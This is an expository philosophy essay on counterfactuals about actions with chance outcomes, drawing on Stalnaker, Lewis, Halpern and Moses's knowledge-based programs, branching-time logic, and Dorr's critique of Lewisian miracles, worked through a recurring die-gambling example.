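# What an action would have changed: minimal revision of histories and actions with chance outcomes

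## Asking what an action would do

A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". Philosophers of language study what makes such statements true, while decision theorists have a more practical interest in them. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start their theory of rational choice from the idea that a person with a serious decision to make should consider each act open to her and ask what would happen if she performed it. One way to answer, called minimal revision, is to take a complete course of events, change it as little as possible so that the agent performs the act, and see what else is different. This is easy enough when the act is switching on a lamp, but not when it is rolling a die, because six different courses of events seem to involve equally small changes and nothing in the act itself determines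 which one to choose.

An agent may roll a fair die or decline. If she rolls, she wins 12 on a six and loses 1 on any other face; if she declines, she gets 0. The expected payoff of rolling is 12 × 1/6 − 1 × 5/6 = 7/6, or about 1.17. She declines anyway. What would have happened if she had rolled?

The complete course of events in which she declines, from the distant past through that evening and into the future, is a history, h. Many philosophers use "possible world" to mean much the same thing. She declines at the moment of choice, t. Logicians of agency use similar notions. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) ("stit" is short for "seeing to it that") gives the example of a doctor who can, at a given moment, supply a patient with anaesthetics or refuse them. The histories are the different ways in which time may have unfolded depending on what the doctor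 and patient do. Likewise, some histories that pass through the gambler's moment of choice include a roll, and others, such as h, do not. Since she doesn't roll in h, "if she had rolled, she would have won" cannot be about h alone.

### Two simpler readings

The simplest reading of "if she had rolled, she would have won" is "either she did not roll or she won". Logicians call this the material conditional, and its truth depends only on whether its two parts are true or false. It is true here because she did not roll, but "either she did not roll or she lost" is true for the same reason. On this reading, any claim about what would have happened if she had taken an action she did not take is true.

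In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker imagines an opinion survey that asks whether it is true or false that if the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons. Being sure that the Chinese will stay out is no reason to answer "true". Stalnaker also denies that the statement requires a causal or logical connection between the if-clause (the antecedent) and the rest (the consequent). A respondent who thinks that domestic politics makes the use of nuclear weapons inevitable will accept the statement while believing that the Chinese have nothing to do with it. Similarly, in the die game, the casino would still have closed at midnight had the agent rolled. She may need to know that, since much of what matters to her will stay the same whatever she does.

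Conditional probability looks more promising, but it measures how good a sign one thing is of another, and one thing can be a sign of another without causing it. It does give the right number in the die game, where the probability of winning given rolling, P(win and roll) / P(roll), is 1/6. A less serious, technical problem is that the fraction is undefined for anyone certain that she declined, because P(roll) is then zero.

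In *Causal decision theories*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an experiment involving toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that makes people fonder of petting cats. He supposes that 20 per cent of the people who pet a certain kitten have the infection, against 10 per cent of those who don't. The kitten itself is free of the parasite. Someone who goes by conditional probability will notice that she is twice as likely to have the infection given that she pets the kitten, and so will not pet it. But she either has the infection already or she doesn't, and this kitten cannot give it to her. Abstaining spares her bad news about her health without improving it, and she loses the pleasure of petting the kitten.

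Probabilities work well for prediction but can mislead when we ask what an action would do. According to *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), this is because probabilities describe the normal relations between things, whereas an action is an intervention that disturbs those relations. Someone could therefore know the probability of every state of the world and still not know how to revise those probabilities when an agent acts.

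Some people still think that conditional probability can guide choice despite this. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would also take a second box, which visibly holds a thousand dollars. Several philosophers recommend taking only the closed box, mainly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes, people who do so end up richer. The dispute is about which number should guide a decision, and both sides can agree that the kitten doesn't infect anyone.

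### The closest histories

Two well-known sentences illustrate different ways of supposing that someone acted differently. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. We judge the first sentence by treating Oswald's innocence as news and adjusting our other beliefs to fit, which is how conditional probability works. According to Yudkowsky, we judge the second by keeping the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, changing the decision, and working out what would follow. Stalnaker had already described this way of thinking. When he wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday, he imagines a world with the same past up to yesterday and the same boss with the same temper, in which he asked.

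But we can't change the act and keep everything else the same. David Lewis, who developed the theory alongside Stalnaker, explains why in a 1973 article reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. If a description changes only the fact that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and leaves alone such details as the orders of the day in his camp and the sound of the oars, it fits no possible world. Keeping every fact that is logically consistent with the act doesn't work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces this difficulty to Nelson Goodman's example of an unstruck match. The match never lit, which is logically consistent with somebody striking it, but anyone who holds that fact fixed will conclude that striking the match would not have lit it. Similarly, the agent in the die game went home with exactly the money she came with. If we hold that fact fixed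 and suppose that she rolled, we have to conclude that she could neither win nor lose money.

Stalnaker's solution starts from Frank Ramsey's suggestion about how people evaluate a conditional. A person adds the antecedent to their beliefs, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires, and checks whether they now believe the consequent. To define when a conditional is true, rather than when someone believes it, Stalnaker replaces the adjusted beliefs with a possible world in which the antecedent holds and which "otherwise differs minimally from the actual world". The conditional is true if the consequent is true in that world. Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) opens with the example that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. This means, roughly, that kangaroos topple over in any state of affairs in which they have no tails and which resembles ours as much as their lacking tails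 permits.

The restriction to close worlds excludes histories in which the die is loaded or the roof falls in while the die is in the air. Without it, the counterfactual would be true only if the agent won in every possible history in which she rolls. On that demanding reading, adding detail to the antecedent could never turn a true counterfactual false, but ordinary counterfactuals do not seem to behave like that. Stalnaker points out that a match may be such that it would light if struck, but not if it had soaked overnight before being struck. Closeness explains this, since the match is dry in the nearest worlds where it is struck. The question is not fully settled, because some linguists and philosophers have revived the demanding reading by letting conversational context determine which possibilities count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, several of them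 fall back on similarity when new possibilities have to be added.

Similarity between whole worlds is vague. Lewis concedes this but says that counterfactuals are vague too, so an account of counterfactuals in terms of similarity can still be exact about how the two are connected. Much of the vagueness goes away for actions, because the agent and the time are given and the natural starting point is the agent's actual past.

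The general scheme can now go into symbols. Let a be an action, here rolling. Let a closeness order rank histories by how little they depart from h. Then

F(h, t, a) is the set of histories h′ such that the agent does a at t in h′, and no other history in which she does a at t is closer to h than h′ is.

We call F(h, t, a) the outcome set and its members revised histories. The sentence "if she had done a at t, C would have been the case" is true at h when C holds in every member of F(h, t, a), though "small departure" still needs a fuller definition. *Ordering Semantics* gives the corresponding rule for conditionals in general and finds that the theories of Stalnaker, Lewis and John Pollock share it, at least in the finite case. The theories differ on ties, since Stalnaker's function returns one world and Lewis lets it return several.

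Suppose, following Lewis, that the die game produces a tie, and that the closest histories with a roll include some for each of the six faces. "If she had rolled, she would have ended up 12 richer or 1 poorer" is true because its consequent holds in all of them. "If she had rolled, she would have won" and "If she had rolled, she would have lost" are both false.

### Chance and credence

The game depends on the die being fair, and fairness is a fact about chance, the objective probability of an outcome given the past and the laws of nature. Chance differs from credence, which is how confident a person is. Lewis illustrates the difference in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* with a coin that will be tossed at noon. Before noon, someone who is sure that the coin is fair and knows nothing else relevant should have a credence of 50 per cent that it will land heads. That afternoon, a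 reliable witness tells her that it landed heads. Her credence should now be close to 100 per cent, although she is still just as sure that the chance just before noon was 50 per cent.

Chances also change over time. Lewis describes someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turning by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turnings, and 78 per cent at 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100 per cent.

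When a person is unsure of the chances, her credence in an outcome should be the average of its possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. In Lewis's example, someone gives 27 per cent credence to the chance of heads being 50 per cent, 22 per cent to its being 35 per cent, and 51 per cent to its being 80 per cent. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62, though the coin need not have a 62 per cent chance of landing heads.

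The game needs only six outcomes, each with a chance of 1/6 at the moment of the roll. Anyone who thinks the exact motion of the hand settles how a die lands can replace the die with a process based on radioactive decay. Lewis offers the same substitution for a coin toss, though he thinks the toss does involve genuine chance, because air resistance depends partly on the chance making and breaking of chemical bonds.

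### Three versions of the die case

In the declined roll, the version told so far, nobody ever rolls the die. The chance of a six, had she rolled, was 1/6, and h contains no result to find later because there was no roll. Our ignorance here differs from that of a gambler who has rolled a die under a cup and not yet looked. That die already shows a definite face, so the chance of a six is now 1 or 0, and only the gambler's credence is still 1/6.

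In the rolled two, the agent does roll, gets a two, and loses 1. The question of what would have happened if she had rolled sounds odd but has an answer, because counterfactuals can have true antecedents. A doctor may say, as evidence that Jones took arsenic, that if he had taken it he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing. Stalnaker requires that when the antecedent is already true, the selected world is the actual one, since no other world resembles the actual world as much as it resembles itself. F(h, t, roll) then contains only h, and "if she rolled, she would get a two" comes out true. Lewis agrees, though he finds the case for this less than compelling and allows that someone might let other worlds tie with the actual one. The result is uncomfortable because the die, the stakes and the chances are the same as in the declined roll, where the outcome set covered six faces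 instead of one.

In the side bet, a second player will roll the die regardless of what the agent does, and the agent can only choose whether to bet on a six at the same stakes. She declines, and the die shows a six. Most people will say that she would have won 12 if she had bet, because her bet would have had no influence on the die. But the roll comes after the moment of choice, t. If closeness to h depends only on sharing its past up to t, the histories in which she bets and the die shows a two are as close as those in which it shows a six, so she has no definite win to regret. To hold the six fixed, the closeness order must also give weight to what happens after t, at least where the agent's action makes no difference to it.

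## Revising a history at the moment of choice

Stalnaker and Lewis said little about how to build a closeness order for a particular case. Thomason (2007), in *Conditionals and Action Logics*, recalls that most people who worked on the logic of conditionals knew about this gap. They could show which inferences hold under every suitable order without constructing one. Overall resemblance does not provide a suitable order, because a small action can have large effects. For example, a history in which somebody presses a button may look nothing like one in which nobody does.

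The computer scientists Halpern and Moses needed an actual order of closeness because they wanted to write programs containing counterfactual tests. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (1998, journal version 2004) defines one for systems of communicating computers, where the designer can list everything that each part of the system might do. This makes the setting artificial but the definition exact, and the definition also applies to a gambler in a casino.

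### Runs, points and protocols

Time passes in whole steps, starting at 0. At each time, every agent has a local state, which contains all the agent's information, such as its clock reading and the messages it has received. The environment's state covers everything else that matters. Together these states make up the global state. A run r assigns a global state to every time, so a run is a history. A point (r, m) is a run r together with a time m. Round m + 1 lies between times m and m + 1. An agent at the point (r, m) is about to act in round m + 1, so m corresponds to the moment of choice, t.

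A protocol is a rule for what an agent may do. Formally, it is a function from local states to nonempty sets of actions, and it is deterministic if each set contains only one action. A joint protocol P consists of one protocol for each agent.

The environment also follows a protocol, which is the most important part of the set-up for actions with chance outcomes. This protocol lists the events that can happen in a given state. For example, it may specify that a network can lose a message, or that it delivers every message within five rounds. The context, γ, includes the environment's protocol, the possible initial states, a function that determines how everyone's actions in a round change the global state, and a set of admissible runs. A run is consistent with P in γ if it is admissible, starts in one of the initial states, and proceeds at every step by actions that P and the environment's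 protocol allow.

### A single departure

Suppose that agent i is at the point (r, m) and we want to know what would happen if i did a next. Halpern and Moses define a set of points, close(i, a, P, γ, (r, m)). A point (r′, m) belongs to this set if r′ meets five conditions:

- (a) r′ is consistent with some joint protocol in the context γ, though not necessarily with P.
- (b) r′ has the same global state as r at every time up to and including m.
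- (c) If i does a in round m + 1 of r, then r′ is r itself.
- (d) If i does not do a in round m + 1 of r, then i does a in that round of r′ and follows its own protocol in all later rounds.
- (e) All the other agents follow P from round m + 1 onwards.

Clause (b) keeps the past unchanged. Clause (a) requires the environment to follow its protocol both before and after the agent departs from hers, so a die still cannot show a seven, and a network that delivers messages within five rounds still does so. Clause (d) allows the agent one departure and then requires her to follow her protocol again. Because only the agent breaks her protocol, the past can stay the same even when every protocol is deterministic.

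In the notation for outcome sets, r corresponds to h and m to t, and the runs in this set are the candidates for F(h, t, a). Halpern and Moses's results hold for any closeness order that "respects protocols", meaning the closest points at which i does a form a nonempty subset of the set just defined. (Their wording also requires the subset to contain the original point, which makes sense only if i already does a.) The most obvious order treats all the candidates as equally close.

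We apply that order to the die game. The gambler's protocol is to decline at time 0 and go home, and she does so in r. We revise r at time 0 so that she rolls.

Suppose first that the casino's electronic die works through a stored list of results, and that the next result is a two. The list is part of the environment's state at time 0, so clause (b) preserves it. If she rolls, the environment's protocol permits only a two, and she goes home 1 poorer. The outcome set contains a single run, so "If she had rolled, she would have lost" is true, even if nobody in the casino knows it. Halpern and Moses point out that there is only one such run whenever the environment and all the agents follow deterministic protocols.

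If a fair die replaces the electronic one, the environment's protocol permits any of six faces after a roll. Six runs, r₁ to r₆, share the past of r, contain the roll and are consistent with every protocol afterwards, so F(r, 0, roll) is {r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₅, r₆}.

Halpern and Moses suggest that such systems may help with the dispute between Stalnaker and Lewis over ties. In these systems, a tie can arise from the way the environment works. But the definition doesn't settle the dispute, because an order that always placed r₆ closest would also respect protocols.

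The six runs also have no probabilities attached. A protocol lists permitted actions without weighting them, so a die loaded to land on six 90% of the time would produce the same outcome set. Calculating the expected payoff of 7/6 requires adding the chances separately.

In the example of the rolled two, clause (c) returns the actual run. Without that clause, the environment could choose again, and five of the six revised runs would show a different face. Clause (c) does not prevent this in the side bet example, so the environment may choose the second player's roll again.

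### When to stop sending a message

Halpern and Moses developed the definition to solve a puzzle about two computers. A sender, S, has to communicate one bit to a receiver, R, over a line that may lose messages in both directions. In one safe solution, S sends the bit every round until it gets an acknowledgement, and R, once it has the bit, sends an acknowledgement every round.

The acknowledgement matters only because S learns from it that the bit has arrived. A more general program is therefore "if S knows that R has received the bit, do nothing; otherwise send the bit". Here an agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true at every point, in every run of the protocol, where the agent's local state is the same as it is now. Programs written this way work on different networks, however S comes by its knowledge.

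Consider a network on which every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive. If S waits for an acknowledgement, it sends the bit ten times, because the acknowledgement arrives ten rounds after S first sends the bit. Under the knowledge-based program, S sends the bit only five times, then stops because it knows that the first copy has arrived. But one copy would have been enough. It seems that S could stop earlier under a program that tells it to do nothing if it knows that R will eventually receive the bit, and otherwise to send the bit.

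No protocol can implement this program. Suppose that S follows a protocol under which it sends the bit at some point. S knows its own protocol, since only the runs of that protocol count towards what it knows, and it knows that the network is reliable. So just before sending, it knows that R will eventually receive the bit, and the program requires it to do nothing. If S instead never sends the bit, R never receives it, so S doesn't know that R will, and the program requires S to send. Neither kind of protocol does what the program requires. Halpern and Moses report that this program was in a draft of *Reasoning about Knowledge*, the 1995 textbook they wrote with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, for several months before they noticed the problem.

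S wrongly treats the message it is about to send as a reason not to send it. Its decision should depend on whether R would receive the bit even without that message. A natural repair is to have S do nothing if it knows that "if S does nothing now, R will eventually receive the bit", and otherwise send the message.

This also fails if we read the conditional as material. Suppose S is about to send the bit. It knows it is doing something, so the if-clause is false and the conditional is true. The program then tells S not to send. If S never sends the bit, the if-clause is true and the then-clause is false. S knows both, so the program tells it to send. Again, no protocol fits the program.

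Under the counterfactual version, S should do nothing if it believes that R would eventually receive the bit even if S did nothing in this round, and should send the bit otherwise. A protocol under which S sends the bit once, at time 3, meets this requirement. At time 3, S considers a run with the same past in which it does nothing in the next round and then returns to its protocol. The protocol has S send only at time 3, so in that run S never sends the bit and R never receives it. S should therefore send, and it does. At every other time S does nothing, so clause (c) makes the actual run the only revised run. R receives the bit in that run, so S should do nothing, as it does.

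Halpern and Moses prove that protocols can implement this program under three delivery guarantees, and that R always ends up with the bit. S sends at most one message in any run if the network delivers every message within five rounds, or if it delivers every message eventually, with no limit on the delay.

The weakest guarantee is harder to deal with. The network may lose any finite number of messages, but if S keeps sending the bit forever, at least one copy gets through. Halpern and Moses assume that R sends nothing back. A timetable with finitely many messages fails because the network may lose them all, and S would then be idle when the program requires it to send. An infinite timetable also fails, because leaving out any one message still leaves infinitely many others, so no particular message is necessary. Halpern and Moses call this a form of the procrastinator's paradox, in which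 it is always safe to put off washing the dishes for one more day.

Their solution is a protocol under which S sends the bit at time 0, and in each later round only if it sent the bit in the previous one. S therefore sends the bit in every round, but if it ever missed one, it would never send the bit again. It would then have sent only finitely many copies, and the network might have lost them all, so every message is necessary. A person could avoid procrastinating in the same way by deciding that dishes not washed today will never be washed, though Halpern and Moses doubt that people would believe this of themselves.

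They present the work as a proof of concept and say that more examples would help. Halpern and Petride (2007) provide some in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Global Function Computation*, which considers networks of many computers. Each computer passes new information to a neighbour only if it believes that the neighbour would not learn it anyway. Several well-known algorithms for choosing a leader among the computers implement essentially this program. They are better evidence for the definition than the two-computer puzzle because other researchers had designed them long before.

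### Runs that never happen

When S follows its protocol, it always sends the bit at time 3. The counterfactual test depends on the run in which S stays silent, which the protocol never produces. Halpern and Moses therefore evaluate counterfactuals over all runs possible in the context, under any protocol.

Enlarging the set of runs has the awkward side effect that S and R know less. In the original set, S did the same thing at time 3 in every run, so it knew what it would do. The larger set includes runs in which S follows some other protocol, so S loses this knowledge, and R can no longer be sure that a message from S reports the true value of the bit.

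Halpern and Moses restore what the agents have lost by ranking the runs. Each run's rank is a natural number or infinity, and more likely runs have lower ranks. The runs of P have rank 0 and all others have higher ranks. An agent believes whatever holds at all the corresponding points of the lowest-ranked runs compatible with its local state. While everybody follows P, these are always runs of P. Halpern and Moses prove that an agent then believes in the larger system exactly what it knew in the smaller one, and that its beliefs are true in every run of P. This is why the counterfactual program has "believes" where the earlier programs had "knows".

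Ranks determine which points an agent thinks she may be at, and closeness determines what would happen from there if she acted differently. A gambler who is certain that she will decline gives rank 0 only to runs in which she declines. She gives higher ranks to the six runs in which she rolls, but she can still use them to work out what rolling would do. She could not do this with conditional probability, which is undefined here because she gives rolling probability 0.

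A rank is much cruder than a probability. Very roughly, a run of rank k has a probability on the order of εᵏ for some small ε. The designer must give rank 0 to the runs of P but can rank the other runs freely, for example by giving them all rank 1 or by counting how many times the agents depart from P.

This choice can change which actions are necessary. Suppose that R need only come to believe the right value of the bit, and that messages arrive within five rounds. S can then send a message if the bit is 0 and stay silent if it is 1, since R will draw the right conclusion once the deadline has passed. Under a second protocol, S sends the bit at a fixed time whatever its value. Whether that message is necessary depends on what R would believe if no message came, which the runs of the protocol don't determine because a message always comes. If R would take silence to mean 0, S doesn't need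 to send a 0. Halpern and Moses prove that this second protocol implements the corresponding program only if the ranking never makes one value of the bit more likely than the other when R has heard nothing.

### The same behaviour with different revisions

In another example from Halpern and Moses, S keeps track of the time and of how many messages it has sent. One protocol has S send the bit if the time is 0, and another has S send it if S has sent no messages yet. Under both, S sends one message in the first round and none afterwards, so the two protocols have the same runs.

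Suppose that S had done nothing in the first round. The clock would have moved on to 1, but the number of messages would still be 0. S would then never send anything under the protocol that uses the clock, but would send the bit once, in the second round, under the protocol that uses the count. The revised runs therefore differ between the two protocols, even though the original run is the same.

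This result is intentional, and it means that h, t and a do not always determine the outcome set. Suppose two gamblers decline the die in identical circumstances and go home. The first would have rolled once and then gone home. The second never starts gambling, but if she did, she would continue until her money ran out. "If she had rolled, she would have gone home at most 1 poorer" is true of the first gambler and may well be false of the second, even though they behave the same way that evening.

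It may still be part of their histories. Whatever in the second gambler's brain would keep her at the table is presumably there before she declines. Halpern and Moses allow for this when they mention that the global state may encode the protocol. In that case, clause (b) carries the protocol over to the revised run along with the rest of the past.

Game theorists are used to specifying what players would do in positions they never reach, since a strategy for a game with several moves covers those positions too. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* (2006) applies the same revision to such games. One player deviates once and then returns to her protocol, while all the others keep to theirs.

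### Histories that share a past

Thomason and Gupta (1980) approached the problem through the logic of time. They put Stalnaker's selection function, which picks out the closest world, into a branching-time structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), such a structure represents all the possible ways a system may develop over time. It is a tree whose points are moments, and each complete path through it is a history. The tree branches only towards the future, so every moment has a single past but may have many futures.

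In *Towards a New Theory of Historical Counterfactuals*, Wawer and Wroński draw a small tree for a coin toss. Its bottom point is the moment when someone decides whether to toss the coin. One branch leads to a moment with no toss. The other leads to the toss, where it divides into heads and tails. All three histories pass through the moment of decision.

The central principle of Thomason and Gupta's theory is Past Predominance. When we compare how close histories are to the actual one, as seen from a given moment, similarities and differences in the past take priority over those in the future. A history in which the gambler has lived exactly the same life until t and then rolls is closer than one in which she took up gambling ten years earlier, however different the first history's future is.

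Past Predominance and clause (b) agree about an action at the moment of choice, as long as the tree contains a history that shares the whole past up to t and includes the action. But Past Predominance also covers suppositions about settled facts. In *Counterfactuals in Branching Time*, Khaitovich (2021) imagines a tournament of philosophers in which Aristotle has beaten Berkeley and is now debating Chrysippus. An admirer remarks that if Chrysippus were debating Berkeley, he would win. Chrysippus's opponent is Aristotle in every history that passes through the present moment. If we considered only those histories, none would satisfy the if-clause, so the remark would be trivially true, and so would the remark that Chrysippus would lose. We have to go back to the first match instead and follow a branch on which Berkeley won.

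The gambler is in the same position five minutes after declining. No history that passes through her present moment contains the roll, so evaluating "if I had rolled" means going back to t. Wawer and Wroński's rule for such cases is to select a history that separated from the actual one as recently as possible and consider it at the same clock time as the present. Khaitovich considers the same-time requirement too strict for counterfactuals in general. Someone who says "if I were 17, I would not be able to buy a bottle of wine" is probably thinking of her own past, rather than of a history in which she is younger today. The requirement causes less trouble for counterfactuals about actions, because actions have dates.

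The effect of holding the past fixed is easier to see by comparison with a theory that drops this requirement. Ju (2024), in *Logic for conditional strong historical necessity in branching time and analyses*, studies sentences such as "if he had stayed in the army, he must have become a colonel". Ju supposes that a speaker accepts unbreakable rules about how the world develops, for example that tigers kill people. To evaluate the sentence, we add the if-clause to these rules and check whether the consequent holds in every history that obeys them all. These histories need not share the actual past.

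Suppose the gambler won 50 at roulette before she declined the die. If we keep that past fixed, she would have gone home either 49 or 62 ahead had she rolled. On Ju's account, histories in which the roulette ball landed elsewhere are also acceptable, so it is false that she must have gone home ahead. That may be the right result for "must", and Ju leaves open whether any ordinary conditionals work this way. But it would be a poor guide for someone who has already won the 50 and is deciding whether to roll.

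But a shared past does not determine what happens next. A history in which the gambler rolls and then sets fire to the casino shares as much of the actual past as one in which she rolls and goes home. If both histories are possible, Wawer and Wroński's rule leaves them tied, just as it does heads and tails, and the selection function chooses between them. Halpern and Moses exclude the fire because arson is not part of her protocol. Past Predominance still gives the future some weight, though less than the past, so it might exclude the fire because none broke out in the actual history.

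The same appeal to the future might preserve the six in the side bet. Wawer and Wroński set aside sentences like "if I had bet tails, I would have won", which they call notoriously difficult for simple branching trees. In *Counterfactuals and historical possibility*, Placek and Muller (2005) instead analyse lost bets in branching space-times, and they replace a vague notion of similarity with an exact order of "comparative closeness". Thomason and Gupta's final theory is considerably more complicated than Past Predominance alone, because they wanted to account for an inference that connects conditionals with what is settled at a given time. Walter Edelberg was the first to see the importance of this inference.

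Thomason later used causal rules to determine what follows an action. In *Conditionals and Action Logics*, he returns to Goodman's match and adds a second one, with both matches dry and unlit and oxygen present. Under the rules, striking the first match lights it and leaves the second as it was. Thomason constructs the selection function from these rules, and it returns a state where the first match is burning and the second is still dry. In *Frank Veltman's Logics for Conditionals Revisited*, he adds that a theory of actions yields a single next state in the deterministic case and several alternative states otherwise. It would yield six states for the roll of a die.

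## When the past and the laws rule the action out

Halpern and Moses let an agent break her protocol once, which is how the gambler can roll while her past stays exactly as it was. The laws of nature allow no such exception. If they are deterministic, the state of the world long before she entered the casino, together with the laws, entails that she declines. No history shares that past, obeys those laws and contains the roll. So these three claims cannot all be true:

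1. If she had rolled, the distant past would have been the same.
2. If she had rolled, events would still have obeyed the actual laws of nature.
3. If she had rolled, she would not have declined.

The third is hard to give up, so a revised history has to change the past, the laws or both.

The problem arises even if some things happen by chance. Radioactive decay could drive the die while deterministic processes in the gambler's brain lead her to decline. Each face would then have a chance of 1/6 once she rolled, but her rolling would still require a change in the past or the laws. In a fully deterministic world, only one face can follow from any complete state, so something else also has to explain why the outcome set contains six faces.

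### Small miracles

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives up the second claim. He calls laws deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly are exactly alike either always or never. Under such laws, a lawful history in which the gambler rolls would differ from h at every moment of the past. Lewis sees no guarantee that the differences would become negligible far enough back, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. We would know far too little about such a history to say what else was true in it.

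Lewis also thinks we don't normally reason this way. Suppose that Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him after all. The second argument backtracks, since it lets a supposition about today change what happened yesterday. Lewis accepts that its conclusion can be true in a conversation that invites it, but says that we soon return to the usual standard, on which Jim would somehow have overcome his pride.

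Backtracking would give the wrong result in the die game. Suppose the gambler is so cautious that she would roll only if she had learned the die was loaded in her favour. Then if she had rolled, the die would have been loaded, and she would probably have won. This may be a sensible inference about her character, but it gives her no reason to roll the fair die in front of her.

Several philosophers pointed out that holding the past fixed is not enough for closeness to give the right answers about counterfactuals. In Kit Fine's version, it is true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a history in which he presses it and a small fault stops the signal looks much more like ours than one in which civilisation ends. If closeness is similarity, the counterfactual seems false.

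In reply, Lewis takes a history in which Nixon doesn't press the button, although the launch system is in perfect working order, and compares it with four in which he does:

- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain shortly before he acts, against the laws of the original history. Everything then proceeds lawfully, and there is a nuclear war.
- Nothing breaks the laws, but the past is different throughout.
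- The extra neurons fire, and a second small miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and he remembers what he did.
- The extra neurons fire, and then a vast miracle stops the signal and removes every trace of what happened, so that the future matches the original exactly.

A "miracle" here is an event that breaks the laws of the original history. The first history has to count as the closest, because it is the one that matches what we think would have happened. Lewis obtains this result with four standards, in decreasing order of importance:

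1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the laws.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the two histories match exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

The first standard rules out the history with the vast cover-up, and the second rules out the lawful history, which never matches the original exactly. The history in which the signal vanishes needs two small miracles, and the second miracle produces only an approximate match, which matters little or not at all.

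None of these standards mentions the direction of time. According to Lewis, the past stays the same and the future does not because a small miracle can make two histories diverge, but only an enormous one can make them match again. The larger miracle would have to change fingerprints, memories, warm wires and light waves on their way into space, each in a different way.

The miracle also has to come slightly before the action. Otherwise, a match that lay a foot from the striking surface right up to t and was struck at t would have to travel a foot in no time. Lewis therefore allows a short transition period before the action, in which the gambler's hand, for example, can reach the die. His revised histories diverge from h a little before t, while those of Halpern and Moses diverge only after t.

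Lewis says he worked backwards from the counterfactuals we accept to the standards that produce them. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, objects that this method will go wrong wherever our intuitions do, and that it doesn't explain why anybody making a decision should care about the resulting counterfactuals. The second objection is more serious here, because the gambler wants to know what rolling would do, whether or not the answer fits the way people talk.

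If the die is a true chance device, Lewis's standards give the expected answer. Once a small miracle has made the gambler roll, no face requires a second miracle, so all six histories tie. The tie depends on the fourth standard, which gives approximate similarity little or no weight. In h, the gambler's wealth doesn't change, and losing 1 is closer to that than winning 12. If approximate similarity counted for much, the histories in which she loses would be closer to h, and "if she had rolled, she would have lost" would be true even though the die is fair.

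In a fully deterministic world the answer is less secure. Which face comes up then depends on exactly which neurons misfire and when, and the second standard favours the latest possible departure from h. If that departure produced a two, the outcome set would contain only twos, though nothing about the die favours a two. Lewis says his standards remain quite vague, so he could measure exact match less finely and let the six faces tie again.

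### A slightly different past

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, argues that Lewis gave up the wrong claim. Dorr's version of the puzzle concerns a person who could have blinked one more time, but it works equally well for the gambler. It has three premises:

- **Past:** some complete and true description of an early stretch of history would still have been true if she had rolled.
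- **Laws:** every true law of nature would still have been true if she had rolled.
- **Closure:** anything that follows from what would have been true if she had rolled would also have been true.

If determinism holds, the description and the laws together entail every truth. So every truth would still have been true if she had rolled, including that she declined. Dorr calls this conclusion Triviality.

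Triviality is hard to accept because it would mean that counterfactual reasoning fails completely in deterministic worlds. Someone who knows how a set of dominoes stands can work out which of them would ring a bell if they fell, and it is hard to believe that this skill depends on the dominoes being subject to chance. Closure is hard to reject because Dorr needs it only for a possible supposition and a finite number of statements, which avoids the known problem cases. The remaining options are to reject Past or Laws.

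Dorr illustrates a problem with rejecting Laws by imagining Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, L. L is true, but Nancy maintains in a public debate that it has exceptions. Nobody has put a glass of water on Frank's lectern. If the past would have been the same had somebody put one there, then L would have been false, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. It seems absurd that a glass of water could have made that difference.

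A defender of Lewis might look for an equally absurd consequence of rejecting Past. The example would need someone who had devoted a career to a description of the early universe detailed enough to entail, given the laws, the absence of the glass. No human being could formulate such a description, because it would have to give an enormous number of quantities to an enormous number of decimal places. Dorr's argument therefore depends on the laws being simple and the past being complicated. This is probably true of any deterministic world we might live in, though Dorr accepts that it might not be true of every possible one.

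Frank's decisions become absurd too. Suppose that he cares more about his life's work than anything else and buys ten lottery tickets whenever he leaves the house. He expects to buy them again today. If he believes that the past is fixed, he must also believe that if he didn't buy them, L would have been false and his career a mistake. So he should buy the tickets merely because he expects to. If Nancy comes to believe L, she has the opposite problem. She would like L to be false, so whichever option she expects to choose, the other looks better.

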